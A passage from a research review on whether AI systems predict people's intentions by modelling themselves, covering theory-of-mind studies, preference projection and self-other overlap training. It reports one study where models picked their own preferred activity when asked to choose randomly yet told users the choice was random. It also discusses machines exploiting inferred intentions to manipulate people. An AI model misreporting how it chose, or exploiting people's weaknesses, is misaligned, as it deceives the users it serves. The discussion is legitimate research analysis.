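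A model could still be good at predicting people without deciding as they do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments". Predicting an experiment's average result is easier in one way than reading an individual's intention, because individual quirks tend to average out. But a model that relied only on self-modelling would do this badly if its own choices were unlike those of the participants.

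Other predictions are consistently skewed. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models predicted how people would react to someone who broke a social norm. They overestimated how punitive people are and how readily people intervene, and their answers varied less than people's did. When asked for the ideal response instead of the likely one, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender. They evidently distinguished what people do from what people should do, so the skew was not just a failure to tell these apart.

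In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) repeated Birch and Bloom's experiment about Vicki and her violin with language models. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. It gave a probability of almost 100% to the answer that matched Vicki's belief, whatever it had been told about where the violin really was. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it reasoned less well about her belief. Yongsatianchot worries that a model without human biases may be worse at predicting real people. That is possible, but GPT-5 was asked for its own answer, not for a prediction of how human participants would answer. The experiment may also have been in GPT-5's training data.

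Researchers have also tried adding explicit inverse planning to a language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), such a system inferred what a person was looking for in 300 scenarios set in an apartment. It was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods, including GPT-4 alone and SimToM. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, which represents a player's behaviour as a computer program. ROTE predicted routine behaviour better than people did, but people were better at predicting behaviour directed at a goal. A machine can therefore predict much of what someone does without identifying any intention, but this works least well for goal-directed behaviour, where intentions matter most.

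### Whether models project their own preferences

If language models used themselves to interpret people, they should make egocentric errors about preferences as well as knowledge. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for such errors in four models of the time, using stories from Ross and colleagues' 1977 research on how people project their own choices onto others. In one story, students vote on whether to write a term paper alone or in teams of three. When the models could choose freely, each picked the same option nearly every time, so Choi and colleagues instead told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree.

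Claude 3 estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work alone when it had supposedly chosen to do so itself, and 40% when it had supposedly chosen teamwork. Each of the four models showed the effect in three of the four stories, though it was generally weaker than in people. However, the researchers had assigned the choices, so the main experiment shows that models use a stated choice as evidence of what others think, but not that they consult preferences of their own.

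*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent models and measured their preferences separately, by first asking them how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, even when they had access to a clock that they could have used to make a random choice. They mostly told the user that the choice was random.

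This is good evidence that a model's own preferences can influence what it does on someone else's behalf. It is weaker evidence of projection, because the user asked for a random choice, not a guess about what they would enjoy. A direct test would be to ask the model to predict the user's choice and check whether its mistakes lean towards its own preferences. People do not always project in such tests. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found no sign of projection in 73 people who alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's.

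Some evidence from language models' internal activity suggests that they can keep different perspectives apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models that read stories about false beliefs. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes could detect what the main character believed separately from what the reader knew to be true, and further results suggested that the models used this information in their answers. In a follow-up on more models, rewording the prompt easily disturbed the information about the character's belief, while that about the reader's knowledge stayed fairly stable. The models are therefore more likely to lose track of another person's perspective than of the reader's.

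### Inferring an intention and adopting it

A machine that reads intentions well will not necessarily help anyone. In Raileanu and colleagues' recipe game, an agent inferred its rival's goal and used it to win. A robot that knows the woman wants more wine could pour her some, hide the bottle, or charge her double for it. The corrections that make its reading more accurate could also make it more dangerous. To allow for her weakness for a third glass, the robot has to know about that weakness, which it could then exploit. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that their division into planner and reward could help define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by their own standards.

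Adopting someone's intention can also mean either pursuing their aim for oneself or helping them achieve it. The system that Kuhn and colleagues built pursued the expert's aim for itself. A helpful robot at the dinner table that infers a wish for wine should fill the woman's glass, not its own. Helping her requires the robot to care whether she gets what she wants, and inferring her intention does not give it that concern.

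In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues hope to build the concern in by training a network so that its internal activity when it deals with another agent becomes more similar to its activity when it deals with itself. They draw on research into empathy, including a study in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's. They hope a network trained this way will be less prone to deceive.

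Overlap of this kind interferes with accurate mind reading. To predict the woman's next move, the robot has to keep its knowledge that the wine is corked separate from her ignorance of it. If training merged the two, the robot would make more egocentric errors, however honest it became. The training would therefore have to increase the overlap between self and other in the robot's goals, but not in its beliefs about what each of them knows. Overlap would not guarantee good treatment either, since a system that treated people exactly as it treated itself might give them what it wants instead of what they want.

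In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for overlap that arises without special training. Small neural networks learned to play Frog and Toad, a game Wyrick designed to encourage cooperation. Wyrick then compared the activity of individual units when one character or the other was in distress, represented in the game as a loss of energy. Some units responded in both cases, much like mirror neurons. These units appeared when the network was neither too large nor too small for the task and when the game linked the fates of the two characters. A network with too much capacity could memorise each situation separately instead of sharing units between them.

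Wyrick also traced how distress affected the networks' decisions, and describes separate circuits for self-preservation and for helping. The finding that small networks share units between self and other is plausible, since sharing saves capacity. The evidence does not support the further claim that these units amount to something like empathy. The networks learned from examples of what to do in a game built around cooperation, so they may have helped only because the examples showed helping. A shared response does not establish concern either, since a unit that is active whenever anyone loses energy could be as useful for exploiting distress as for relieving it.

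### When self-modelling would help

Self-modelling is most useful when a machine has to interpret someone it knows nothing about. It should work best where the situation largely determines behaviour. A robot and a dinner guest have to move around the same chairs and walls, so the robot can use its own route planner to make a reasonable first guess about where she is going. The planner is much less useful for predicting whether she will have another drink, because that depends more on her own preferences.

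The machine would also need to treat its own case as a guess about other people. In the wine example, the mistake came from fixing β at 5. A machine that considered a range of values would have drawn a weaker conclusion from a single choice and lost much less when the woman turned out to be different. It should be just as cautious when it has little evidence. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model saw a single action in a block-stacking task, judged that the action did not help distinguish between the possible goals, and rated them all equally likely.

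Data about people can then correct the guess. *Whose Values?* (2025) compared how people and GPT-4o judged which values social media posts expressed. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people's judgements and 0.165 between a person's and GPT-4o's. After GPT-4o was trained further on posts that people had largely agreed about, its correlation with a person rose to 0.294. A person would then agree with the model more than with another person chosen at random, and about as much as with the average of eight or more people. However, the training improved the model's account of what readers in general see in a post, which may differ from what the writer meant.

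A machine can ask a particular person what they mean. *VISTA* (2026) estimates an individual's values from a few survey answers. It keeps a probability for each possibility, picks the question likely to be most informative, and stops when further questions would add little. People can also check the result, as in *AI and My Values* (2026), which studied what people thought of the values a language model had extracted from their casual conversations.

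Asking people what they want does not fully avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Answering is also behaviour, and a perversely irrational person would give perverse answers. People's accounts of their own values also vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions. So a machine that asks still assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. But that is a safer assumption about the woman at the table than that she makes decisions the way the machine does.
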